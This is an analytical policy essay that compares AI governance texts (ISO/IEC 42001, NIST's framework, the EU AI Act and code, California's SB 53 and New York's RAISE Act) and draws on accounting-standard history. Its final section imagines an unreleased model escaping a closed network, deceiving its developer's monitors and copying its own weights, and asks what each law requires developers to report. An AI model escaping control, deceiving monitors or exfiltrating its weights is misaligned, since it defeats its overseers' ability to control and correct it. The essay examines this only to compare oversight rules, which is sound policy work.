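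Simmons expected accounting to move towards American rules. That was reasonable in 2001, when large European companies were adopting US GAAP and even Easdaq, a European share market that the Commission had promoted, had chosen it. A year later the EU committed to the international standards. Simmons had noticed that European officials found these easier to accept politically than American rules, but she thought they mostly made American preferences look multilateral. Europe's decision created a second large market, which her framework, built around a dominant centre, did not anticipate.

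Her two questions are still useful for AI, though the answers probably differ between types of standard. ISO/IEC 42001 resembles accounting standards. Companies want the certificate because customers ask for it, and a firm without one does little harm in other countries. Frontier models are closer to money laundering, where voluntary standards had achieved little and countries needed inspections and the threat of exclusion. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes how someone could misuse an AI system from one country to cause harm in another, or in several at once. A country that restricts a dangerous capability may also increase the profits of developers elsewhere that still offer it. Strict rules might instead attract customers, as they did for banks, but only if customers could tell which models were safer.

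Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules without a treaty. In her account, companies that want to sell to Europe's large consumer market have to follow its strict rules, and may follow them everywhere because running two versions would cost more. Some of these companies later ask their own governments to impose the same rules on local competitors. The effect also requires that the EU can enforce its rules and that the people or things it regulates cannot easily move away, a condition that consumers meet far better than capital does.

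The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for some of the AI Act's requirements than for others. A developer that documents for European regulators how it trained a model can use the same documentation in other countries. But it can add a notice to its product for European users only, switch off a feature in Europe, or release a model there later. Accounting is a poor example of the Brussels effect, because the EU used its market to spread rules that a private board in London had written.

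### Letting standards compete

All these accounts treat rival standards as a problem to solve or a contest to win. Sunder and Dye (2001), in *Why Not Allow the FASB and IASB Standards to Compete*, considered letting American companies choose between the two boards' standards. A board that could lose users would have more reason to write efficient standards and resist interest groups. A company could also tell investors something about itself by choosing the more demanding standard. If a narrow group took control of one board, companies could switch to the other's standards.

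They also give the arguments against competition between standards. Competition might set off a race to the bottom, and most readers of accounts cannot judge the technical differences between standards. Having rival standards might also mean losing network effects, though defenders of competition deny this. Hans Hoogervorst, as chair of the IASB, later urged the SEC to let American companies choose IFRS. The CFA Institute's *Optional Use of IFRS and Private Company Standards* (2013) objected that a choice would make American companies harder to compare with one another.

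Competition between standards works best when the people who would suffer from a weak standard are also the buyers. An investor who distrusts a company's accounts can refuse to buy its shares, which gives the company a reason to choose a standard that investors trust. Similarly, a hospital could favour an AI supplier certified to a demanding standard. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model have usually bought nothing from its developer, so they cannot put pressure on it by switching to a competitor.

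### The case for copying accounting

Several writers have proposed accounting as a model for AI oversight. The AI Disclosures Project's *One Year Later* (2025) reprints an essay by the project's co-director, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. In his account, American accountants responded to the stock market crash of 1929 by standardising methods that businesses already used. Congress then required companies selling shares to the public to report their finances regularly, but left the details to the accounting profession. O'Reilly wants AI companies to share and formalise the measurements they already use to run their systems. These could grow into "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". Auditors would check the reports, and markets would scrutinise what companies published.

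A year after its founding, the AI Disclosures Project conceded that it had made little progress at first because it had struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology. It has since turned to the logs and monitoring data that companies already collect, and to the technical protocols through which AI systems communicate. Its experience is a small but direct test of the analogy with accounting. Accountants in the 1930s, by contrast, could draw on centuries of shared bookkeeping practice.

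Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more confident. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies already have safety frameworks, review committees and outside testers. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. The companies lack a written standard and independent auditors to check that they follow it. Gadinis does not want a new federal agency to supply these, because a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 left every agency except the Federal Reserve answering to the White House.

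He writes that accounting "solved this exact problem fifty years ago". By his account, the IASC was a club until the SEC refused to recognise its rules without reform. Members of its successor, the IASB, had to give up their ties to firms. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the IASB's standards.

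The reforms made the board more independent but did not free it from political pressure. European governments forced a rule change on the IASB within days in October 2008, and in 2025 the SEC's chairman used the IASB's funding problems to threaten its access to American markets. The court decision that worries Gadinis also covers the SEC, whose recognition gives the FASB's rules their legal force. A private AI board might write its standards independently, but it would still need a public authority to make companies follow them. It would also need funding, which is a pressing concern now that AI companies are planning their own standards body.

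*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, as financial auditors do. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors, on the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The supervisor could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, Jim Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made as events happen. A financial auditor can compare a company's sales with invoices and bank statements from the day of each sale. Without similar records of tests and decisions, an AI auditor has to rely on what staff remember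 or choose to write down afterwards.

### Where AI differs

Bad accounts most directly threaten those who lent a company money or bought its shares, though they can also hurt outsiders, as Lehman's collapse did. Lenders and shareholders have a reason to read the accounts and can often sue if the figures mislead them. O'Reilly's proposal relies on that kind of scrutiny. With frontier AI, many of the people at risk have no dealings with the developer, and investors who read its safety reports may care mainly about whether its revenue will grow.

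Profit is also easier to measure than AI safety. It involves judgement, as the dispute over loan losses made clear, but a bank can eventually check its estimates against actual defaults. Safety has no common unit, and a developer may wrongly believe for years that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards. It finds that concepts such as fairness and transparency are hard to turn into technical requirements, and that even standards on testing for bias and robustness often set no numerical limits. Two committees could therefore adopt identically worded AI standards, and the people applying them could still measure different things.

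Better auditing would help only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two beyond current technical and organisational capabilities. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. Financial audits miss deception too, but their methods are established enough for regulators to require an audit every year.

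AI also changes much faster than companies' finances. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. Standards take years to write. Almost twelve years passed between the Norwalk Agreement and the common revenue standard, and JTC 21 was five years old when EN 18286 appeared. Rapid change could still help convergence, because if every committee must keep rewriting its rules, each gives up less by joining a common rewrite, as the accounting boards did on revenue.

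The SEC could require Daimler-Benz to reconcile its accounts because the company wanted to list in New York. No American authority has comparable general control over who may sell AI. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, all familiar parts of financial reporting. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a planned ten-person board would oversee safety. Large customers and insurers could make audits a condition of doing business, as Brundage's group suggests for government purchasing. That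 would give a standard some force, though a developer could sell to customers who don't require audits.

Political rivalry makes agreement harder still. The main parties to the accounting negotiations were the United States and its allies, and even they guarded their control over the rules. Schiff describes governments competing to write the definitive rules for AI, partly to export their own values and appear as leaders. Such a government may refuse a common standard because a rival wrote it, even if the standard would benefit its own companies. In the game, this makes switching less attractive for political reasons that a technical committee cannot remove.

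AI governance may not need to follow a single precedent. Microsoft asked experts to compare institutions for aviation, nuclear power, climate science and finance, and concluded that deciding which of their functions AI needs matters more than choosing one institution to imitate. As a large AI supplier, Microsoft benefits from rules that work across borders, but Simmons's cases support the same approach. Accounting is a reasonable guide for ordinary certificates and company reporting, while the Financial Action Task Force may be a better guide for dangerous capabilities.

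### Conditions to check against the AI evidence

- **Cost of switching:** Common text is more likely where committees are writing new rules at the same time than where companies have already built their systems around one standard.
- **Shared measurements:** Standards have converged in a useful sense only if the same model would get the same result under each, so definitions and test methods matter as well as headings.
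- **Control of a market:** Some authority or large customer has to be able to turn away developers that do not comply.
- **Early recognition:** If regulators accept each other's certificates while the requirements still differ, they will have less reason to remove the differences.
- **Who bears the harm:** Where it falls on outsiders and developers can choose their certifier or jurisdiction, recognition needs a common minimum that all of them must meet.
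- **Speed of checking:** Auditors must be able to repeat their work when a model changes, or a common certificate will soon describe a system that no longer exists.

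## How far the ISO, NIST and EU texts agree

A company that sells AI software in Europe and America may have to deal with ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and the European standard EN 18286. All four call for managing risks, keeping records, arranging human oversight and monitoring systems after release. But they address different parties, define risk differently and leave different amounts to the company's judgement, so work done for one often only partly satisfies another.

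### What each text requires, and of whom

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard for any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. It requires managers to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, audit their own processes and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as data and suppliers. The organisation selects the controls it needs and explains its choices in a Statement of Applicability. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*).

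NIST's voluntary framework, released in January 2023, has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers what a system is for and whom it might affect, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what to do about the risks found. These divide into 72 subcategories, which describe results and leave the method open. A 2024 companion document on generative AI adds more than 200 suggested actions. Colorado's 2024 AI law let companies cite the framework, or ISO/IEC 42001, in their defence, but Dhiman notes that the state repealed that law in 2026 and left the provision out of its replacement.

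Duties under the AI Act depend on the system and on the company's role. The provider, which develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, has the most duties. It must manage risks, govern its data, document the system, keep logs, write instructions, design for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and security. Article 17 also requires it to run a quality-management system. An employer that uses the system has fewer duties, which include following the instructions and assigning people to oversee it. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a study of AI rules for transport systems, points out that a customer that retrains a supplied model on its own data may become the provider and take on the additional duties.

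EN 18286 fills in the detail of Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment, defines quality as meeting legal requirements, while ISO 9001, the general quality standard, also counts what customers expect. The published version is intended mainly for providers of high-risk systems. Other companies can use it, but Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), three specialists at the certifier BSI, warn in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* that their certificates would mean very little, because it is easy to meet every requirement if the law requires almost nothing of a system. BSI sells certification, so this warning runs against its commercial interest.

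### A job-screening tool under the four texts

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The Act classes such tools as high-risk, and its duties for them begin on 2 December 2027. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's data-protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about people, may also apply.

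The table lists the main documents, tests and decisions. "If selected" marks an ISO control that the company may leave out if it can justify doing so.

| Item | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | AI Act and EN 18286 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Managers assign roles | Managers assign roles | Provider assigns roles for every system | Shared |
| Risk assessment | Risks to the organisation's objectives, plus effects on people | Risks in the setting where recruiters use the tool | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Differs in form |
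| Training data | Data-quality controls, if selected | Description of the data and measurement of harmful bias | Relevant, representative data and checks for bias | Differs in form |
| Tests | Verification and validation, if selected | Tests of accuracy, security and fairness | Tests before release against limits the provider has set | Differs in form |
| Technical records | Company decides most of the content | Records of risks and test results | Technical file whose contents the law lists | Differs in form |
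| Human oversight | Documented procedures | Defined human roles | Design that lets recruiters understand and override a ranking | Differs in form |
| Decision to release | Company applies its own criteria | Managers decide whether to proceed | Provider declares that the tool meets the Act | Differs in form |
| Monitoring after release | Review of the management system, and of the tool if selected | Continued tracking of risks | Monitoring plan for each system | Differs in form |
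| Statement of Applicability | Required | None | None | ISO only |
| Strategy for legal compliance | None | None | Required | EU only |
| Reports of serious incidents to authorities | None | None | Required | EU only |
| CE marking and registration | None | None | Required | EU only |

Most of the items differ in form, which can mean a lot of extra work. For human oversight, a written procedure naming who reviews disputed rankings might satisfy an ISO auditor. Under the Act, the company also has to build the tool so that a recruiter can see why an applicant scored badly and overrule the score. The procedure would still be useful, but the company might have to redesign the product.

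Incident reporting is an entirely additional requirement. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights is a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by the screening tool could qualify. The provider would have to investigate and, if it found at least a plausible link to the tool, report the incident within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure.

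Some passages in the draft are less binding than they look. It calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential" when a company develops a recruitment system, but the sentence is an example attached to a recommendation, so a provider that consulted nobody could still comply with the standard. A comparison that matched topics without separating requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should") would overstate what the European text adds.

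### Two meanings of risk

The texts differ most over risk assessment. ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect may be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a company's lost profit is not a risk under the Act unless someone also suffers harm.

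A hypothetical employer has two AI systems. One screens 10,000 applications a year for 100 jobs and wrongly rejects 300 suitable people, many because they took time off to raise children. The employer still fills every job with someone suitable, so its hiring hardly suffers. The employer estimates a 1% chance each year of losing a discrimination case, at a cost of €5 million, which is an expected loss of €50,000. The other system forecasts how much stock to order. There is a 10% chance each year that a bad forecast will cost €2 million, an expected loss of €200,000, but nobody outside the company would be hurt.

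If the employer's objectives are purely financial, the stock forecaster is four times as risky as the screening tool. The screening tool is much riskier when risk is measured by harm to people, because 300 applicants lose a fair chance of a job every year. The definition the employer follows could therefore change which system gets most of its attention.

ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this gap. It requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. If the employer also made fair hiring one of its objectives, the ranking might match the European one. But the employer decides how much weight to give fair hiring against cost and speed, whereas the Act fixes the interests a provider must protect.

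NIST's framework falls between the two. Like the Act, it combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, but those consequences can be good or bad and can affect an organisation as well as people.

The Act decides which systems are high-risk mostly by using a list of purposes, which includes hiring, and not by applying its own definition of risk. If the provider improved the screening tool until it wrongly rejected three people a year instead of 300, an assessment under NIST's framework would show much less risk, but the tool would still be high-risk under the Act. A chatbot that keeps lonely teenagers company is not on the list, even though an assessment might find that it could seriously harm them.

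Dhiman cites a substantial legal literature that criticises the list for misjudging risk in this way. But a list lets providers tell in advance which duties apply, and stops them from escaping those duties by producing favourable measurements of their own products. Dhiman recommends that companies record all three results separately and never average them. This is sensible for compliance, but it implies that no crosswalk can remove the disagreement, and that removing it would require changing one of the definitions or the list.

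### How crosswalks are built

A crosswalk matches the requirements of one text to those of another. The simplest ones list related passages side by side. For example, NIST matches three clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, on planning, risk assessment and risk treatment, to its own subcategory on deciding how much risk management an organisation needs. Others are much coarser, such as one hosted by NIST (2025) that matches the whole Govern function to ten clauses and sub-clauses of ISO's guidance on AI risk.

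These tables help readers find related passages, but they do not establish that a company meeting one requirement also meets the other. NIST includes a crosswalk in its *Crosswalk Documents* only if it reflects NIST's own framework accurately, uses a free resource and contains no advertising. NIST's conditions do not require the crosswalk to reflect the other text accurately.

Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies a more informative method to ISO/IEC 42001 than a simple table, which would show only that two requirements match. It records whether the requirements are equal, one contains the other, they overlap in part, or they are unrelated. For example, one rule might require a company to test its tool for bias every year, and another might require it to also publish the results each year. A company that meets the second rule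 always meets the first, but a company that meets the first may not meet the second.

Butt and colleagues give the fullest account of how to build a crosswalk. They broke the texts into single obligations, labelled each by subject and type of evidence required, and compared them in pairs. They first asked whether both obligations require the same action on the same thing, such as checking the quality of a dataset. If so, they asked whether one document would prove compliance with both, and whether meeting one always means meeting the other. They merged matching obligations into a single control, using the strictest version, and listed the evidence a company would need.

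In its example on data, the group started with four obligations from ISO, five from the EU and three from NIST. All twelve concerned datasets, but some required checks on quality and others required checks for unfair bias, so the group split them into two controls. For data quality, it judged that anyone who met the EU version would also meet the other two. One EU provision, which had no counterpart in the other texts, permits a provider to process sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions. The maker of a tool that screens applicants might need this permission, because it is hard to check whether the tool treats ethnic groups equally without knowing applicants' ethnicity.

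### What the published crosswalks found

Butt and colleagues reduced 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001 (55), the AI Act (37) and NIST's framework (62) to 12 controls. In a transport system with AI in vehicles, at the roadside and in the cloud, the controls covered 52 of the ISO obligations, 34 of the AI Act's and 55 of NIST's, or about 92% on average. By the group's count, a company would need 20 documents instead of 37, and 16 of the 20 would serve all three texts.

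The reduction from 154 obligations to 12 controls depends partly on how broad the controls are. A single control on documentation covers 18 obligations, although ISO asks for documents in general terms and the Act lists their contents. Where merged obligations differ, the control uses the strictest version. The 12 controls therefore suggest that a company could satisfy most of the requirements by meeting the strictest ones, but they don't show that the three texts require the same things.

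The 92% also depends on what the group counted. Before starting, it left out eight of roughly 45 European obligations and ten of NIST's 72 subcategories. The eight obligations concern outside assessors, public authorities and CE marking. With the excluded items restored, coverage would fall to about 76% for each text. Leaving them out is reasonable for an engineer deciding what to build, but the eight obligations are some of the most important for a company that wants to know whether its ISO work will get it through European procedures.

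The paper also has problems with accuracy. It states that all 154 obligations lead to a control, which is hard to reconcile with the 13 that the controls do not cover. Its catalogue cites ISO controls numbered as high as A.18, although the standard's annex ends at A.10. The group's software found no broken links, but it checked only whether the catalogue's entries connected to one another, not whether they matched the standards. Butt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They tested the crosswalk on four invented transport systems, and no outside expert or auditor had reviewed it.

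Dhiman's taxonomy, from August 2026, covers AI in general and is less mechanical. Dhiman read the official texts and commentary on them, labelled the main concepts and sorted them into eight subjects: accountability, risk, data, transparency, human oversight, robustness, monitoring and suppliers. Each of the three texts has provisions on all eight. Dhiman then compared the texts in five "layers": their purpose, what they govern, how they treat risk, which controls they contain and what evidence they produce. The texts agree mostly on subjects and controls, and differ in the other layers in ways that simple crosswalks miss.

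Dhiman's paper does not count matched obligations, and its taxonomy has not been field-tested. The taxonomy is one person's reading, based partly on commentary from firms that sell compliance services. Butt's group also arrived at eight subjects, but Dhiman had read and cited its paper, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the material naturally divides into eight. An earlier comparison by West, Hubbard and Friedman, which included Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, likewise found significant common ground without measuring it.

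The crosswalks suggest that the three texts cover nearly the same subjects and that a company can reuse much of its paperwork across them. There is no reliable figure for how far their requirements agree, because the answer changes with the size of the units compared and with what the researchers leave out.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy Article 17

The European Commission asked for EN 18286 because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's requirement to run a quality-management system. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act.

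ISO/IEC 42001 is about whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while Article 17 concerns a provider's ability to make sure that each of its high-risk systems complies with the law. The screening company can also leave out ISO controls it considers unnecessary, but not parts of Article 17.

Some duties in CEN-CENELEC's draft are missing from the ISO standard altogether. The draft's comparison of the two standards' clauses shows no ISO counterpart to the strategy for legal compliance, in which a provider sets out how it will meet each requirement. Naderi and colleagues also found no counterpart to reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. They rated the overlap as high for leadership, planning, staff competence, documents and internal review. These ratings are their own assessment, but they fit the draft, which includes several modified ISO clauses.

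A company with an ISO certificate has therefore already done part of the work. The screening company could keep its policy, training records and internal audits. It would have to add the compliance strategy, detailed requirements and test limits for the tool, a full technical file, a monitoring plan and a procedure for reporting incidents.

Even EN 18286 would cover only some of the legal requirements. An annex lists them, and in the draft they were mainly those of Article 17. The draft covered risk management only if the provider also used a risk management system that complied with Article 9, the subject of a separate standard. Accuracy, data quality and cybersecurity also have their own standards. The screening company could therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still gain no presumption that its rankings were accurate or fair.

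### Same clause, different practice

Matching clauses can still lead to different results. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to test each system against "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable" measures but lets them choose the numbers. Suppose two companies test identical screening tools that shortlist 30% of the men who apply and 24% of equally qualified women, so the women's rate is 80% of the men's. One company has set its minimum at 75% and passes the tool, while the other has set it at 90% and fails it, although both have followed the same clause. The accounting boards had a similar problem with "probable", but a careful reader could find that difference in the definitions, whereas this one appears only in the companies' test plans.

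The same document may also get very different scrutiny under the three texts. An ISO certifier's auditor may examine a report on the screening tool's training data as one of several samples. NIST's framework doesn't require anyone to examine it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool normally assesses itself, and an authority may or may not ask for the report later. Schiff warns that standards for processes are easier to verify but can encourage superficial box-ticking, while standards for results can be hard to audit and easy to game. The accounting studies found that stricter checking was associated with larger gains than common rules were, but the wording of two AI clauses doesn't show how strictly anyone will check compliance with them.

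Comparing texts can also exaggerate differences in practice. A company that sells the same screening tool everywhere may build it to the European requirements and use the same tests and records for its ISO audit. Its practice would then be uniform even though the texts differ.

Researchers could measure how much practice differs by giving the complete file on one screening tool to several auditors working under each text and comparing their findings. If auditors applying the same text disagreed as much as auditors applying different texts, common wording would do little to make their conclusions comparable. Butt's group plans a more basic test of whether different people would label the same obligations the same way.

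## How far the rules for the most capable models agree

The texts compared so far mostly do not cover frontier models. The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, and people can use a frontier model for almost anything, including designing a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Separate rules address those dangers: a European code of practice, laws in California and New York, a voluntary US federal scheme, and developers' own safety frameworks.

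The AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a developer can sign the EU's code to show how it meets them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the measures on dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June.

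| | EU code | California | New York | Federal order | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for groups earning over $500 million | Same as California | Developers that volunteer, if their models pass a classified threshold | The company that wrote it |
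| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and others the developer identifies | Weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight, above a set scale of harm | Same as California | Cyberattacks | Company's choice, usually weapons and cyberattacks |
| Publication | Full documents to the regulator, summaries to the public where needed | Framework and a report on each new model | Same as California | None | Framework |
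| Who checks | EU AI Office | Attorney general | New state office and attorney general | National Security Agency (NSA) | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None | None, unless a law or contract enforces it |

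### Size, money and capability

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue otherwise and the Commission can add smaller models. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations in total would exceed the European threshold but not either state's. Both states count later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore exceed their thresholds if fine-tuning added 2 × 10^25.

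Both states add a revenue test. A developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework. A smaller developer must publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so.

The federal order uses capability instead. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models" by testing how good they are at hacking. A start-up's model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and was unusually good at finding software flaws could therefore qualify under the European and federal schemes but under neither state law.

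The rules also cover different harms. California and New York define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The European code has no equivalent casualty threshold and requires developers to consider harmful manipulation. A signatory to the code would have to assess the risk that a model could sway an election by sending each voter a different lie, which the state laws would not require.

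### Who sees the evidence

SB 53 lets the public read documents that the EU may keep between the developer and the regulator. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, whenever they release a new frontier model, a transparency report. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain what they removed. Under the European code, developers have five business days after confirming a framework to send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models. They also send it a report on each model before release. The public gets summaries only where these would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

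The code also requires more analysis. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to define risk tiers, justify them, and estimate when a future model will reach a higher tier than any existing model has reached. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. California only requires them to describe their approach to using outside assessors, so a company that used very few could still comply by describing that honestly.

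The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer with annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion for breaching the Act, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Because of this gap, a developer would probably follow the European rule more carefully, even where California's was stricter.

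### How New York came to copy California

The two state laws are the clearest example of convergence among these rules. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating an amendment, which she signed separately on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one that repeats much of SB 53 word for word.

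New York could do this easily because its law had not yet taken effect and no developer had built a compliance system around it. The state still kept its own deadline for reporting incidents, and Wiley describes the result as another unique state standard.

California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but the wording of the two laws differs. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so New York might reject a vague framework that California accepted.

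The laws could also become less alike, because neither state has to follow the other's changes. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the RAISE Act and can add reporting requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and its developers, considering the thresholds in federal and international rules.

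### A federal threshold that nobody can read

Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

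Developers may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests, because a company that expects the government to intervene anyway has a good reason to cooperate early. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Gadinis writes that Anthropic restricted its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April and widened access in July, after the federal government approved.

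The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers for money, assess the models first. This would give the government a second opinion. The tests could also stay secret, which is reasonable if publishing them would help attackers, but outsiders still could not tell whether the federal threshold matched those in companies' frameworks.

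### Who signed the European code

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 28 companies had signed all three chapters of the code by April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the EU AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

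Meta was not on the list. It had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list either, although Europeans can download powerful models from several of them. The AI Act still applies to companies that offer models in the EU but have not signed, and the AI Office has to judge their evidence of compliance case by case.

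The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, so counting signatures overstates its reach. Even for those companies, the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Signing therefore gives a company less legal assurance than following a harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity. The Commission has not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

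### One escape under each set of rules

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on a closed network. The model finds a flaw, reaches the internet and runs on a rented server for six hours before staff stop it. It harms nobody and doesn't try to hide.

The developer would not have to report this in California or New York, where the law treats losing control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The European code would probably not require a report either, but it would require the developer to review its framework if this near miss suggested that the model's risks were unacceptable.

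Small changes to the scenario produce different results. The table assumes that the model falls under each regime and that nothing else about the incident makes it reportable. The European deadlines come from the code's ninth commitment.

| What the model also did | California | New York | EU code | Federal order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | No report | No report | No report | No report |
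| Deceived the developer's monitors in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | 72 hours | No report | No report |
| Copied its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to an outside server | No report | No report | 5 days | No report |
| Seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, causing $200 million of damage but no injuries | No report | No report | 2 days | No report |
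| Caused a death | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days | No report |

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, New York's to the new office in its Department of Financial Services, and the European ones to the AI Office. California and New York also require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

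The state laws do not require developers to report deception during a test that was meant to bring it out. This avoids punishing developers for looking for dangerous behaviour, but it makes reporting depend on the purpose of the test. The incident in the second row would be reportable if staff had been testing the model's programming skills, but not if they had been testing whether it would deceive its monitors.

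The states require a stolen or escaped copy of a model to be reported only if it leads to death or bodily injury. By then, the developer may be unable to delete the copy. The European rule gives the authorities a chance to act before anyone is hurt. But it does not cover deception that leaves the weights in place and causes no harm, although the states treat such deception as a warning in itself.

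The deadlines also start at different times. Suppose staff find logs on the first day that make the deception likely and confirm it a week later. New York's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the report would be due by the fourth day. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If a court took this to mean the day of confirmation, the report would not be due until the fourth week. In Europe, the period starts when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a serious disruption to critical infrastructure is enough to require a report.

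Location also matters, because the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the rented server was in Oregon and the company had trained and tested its unreleased model entirely in California, it might not have to send New York a report.

California may still learn of an escape that is not reportable. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These assessments cover the risk that a model will get around its developer's oversight. But a developer could discuss that risk in general terms without mentioning what happened on the rented server.

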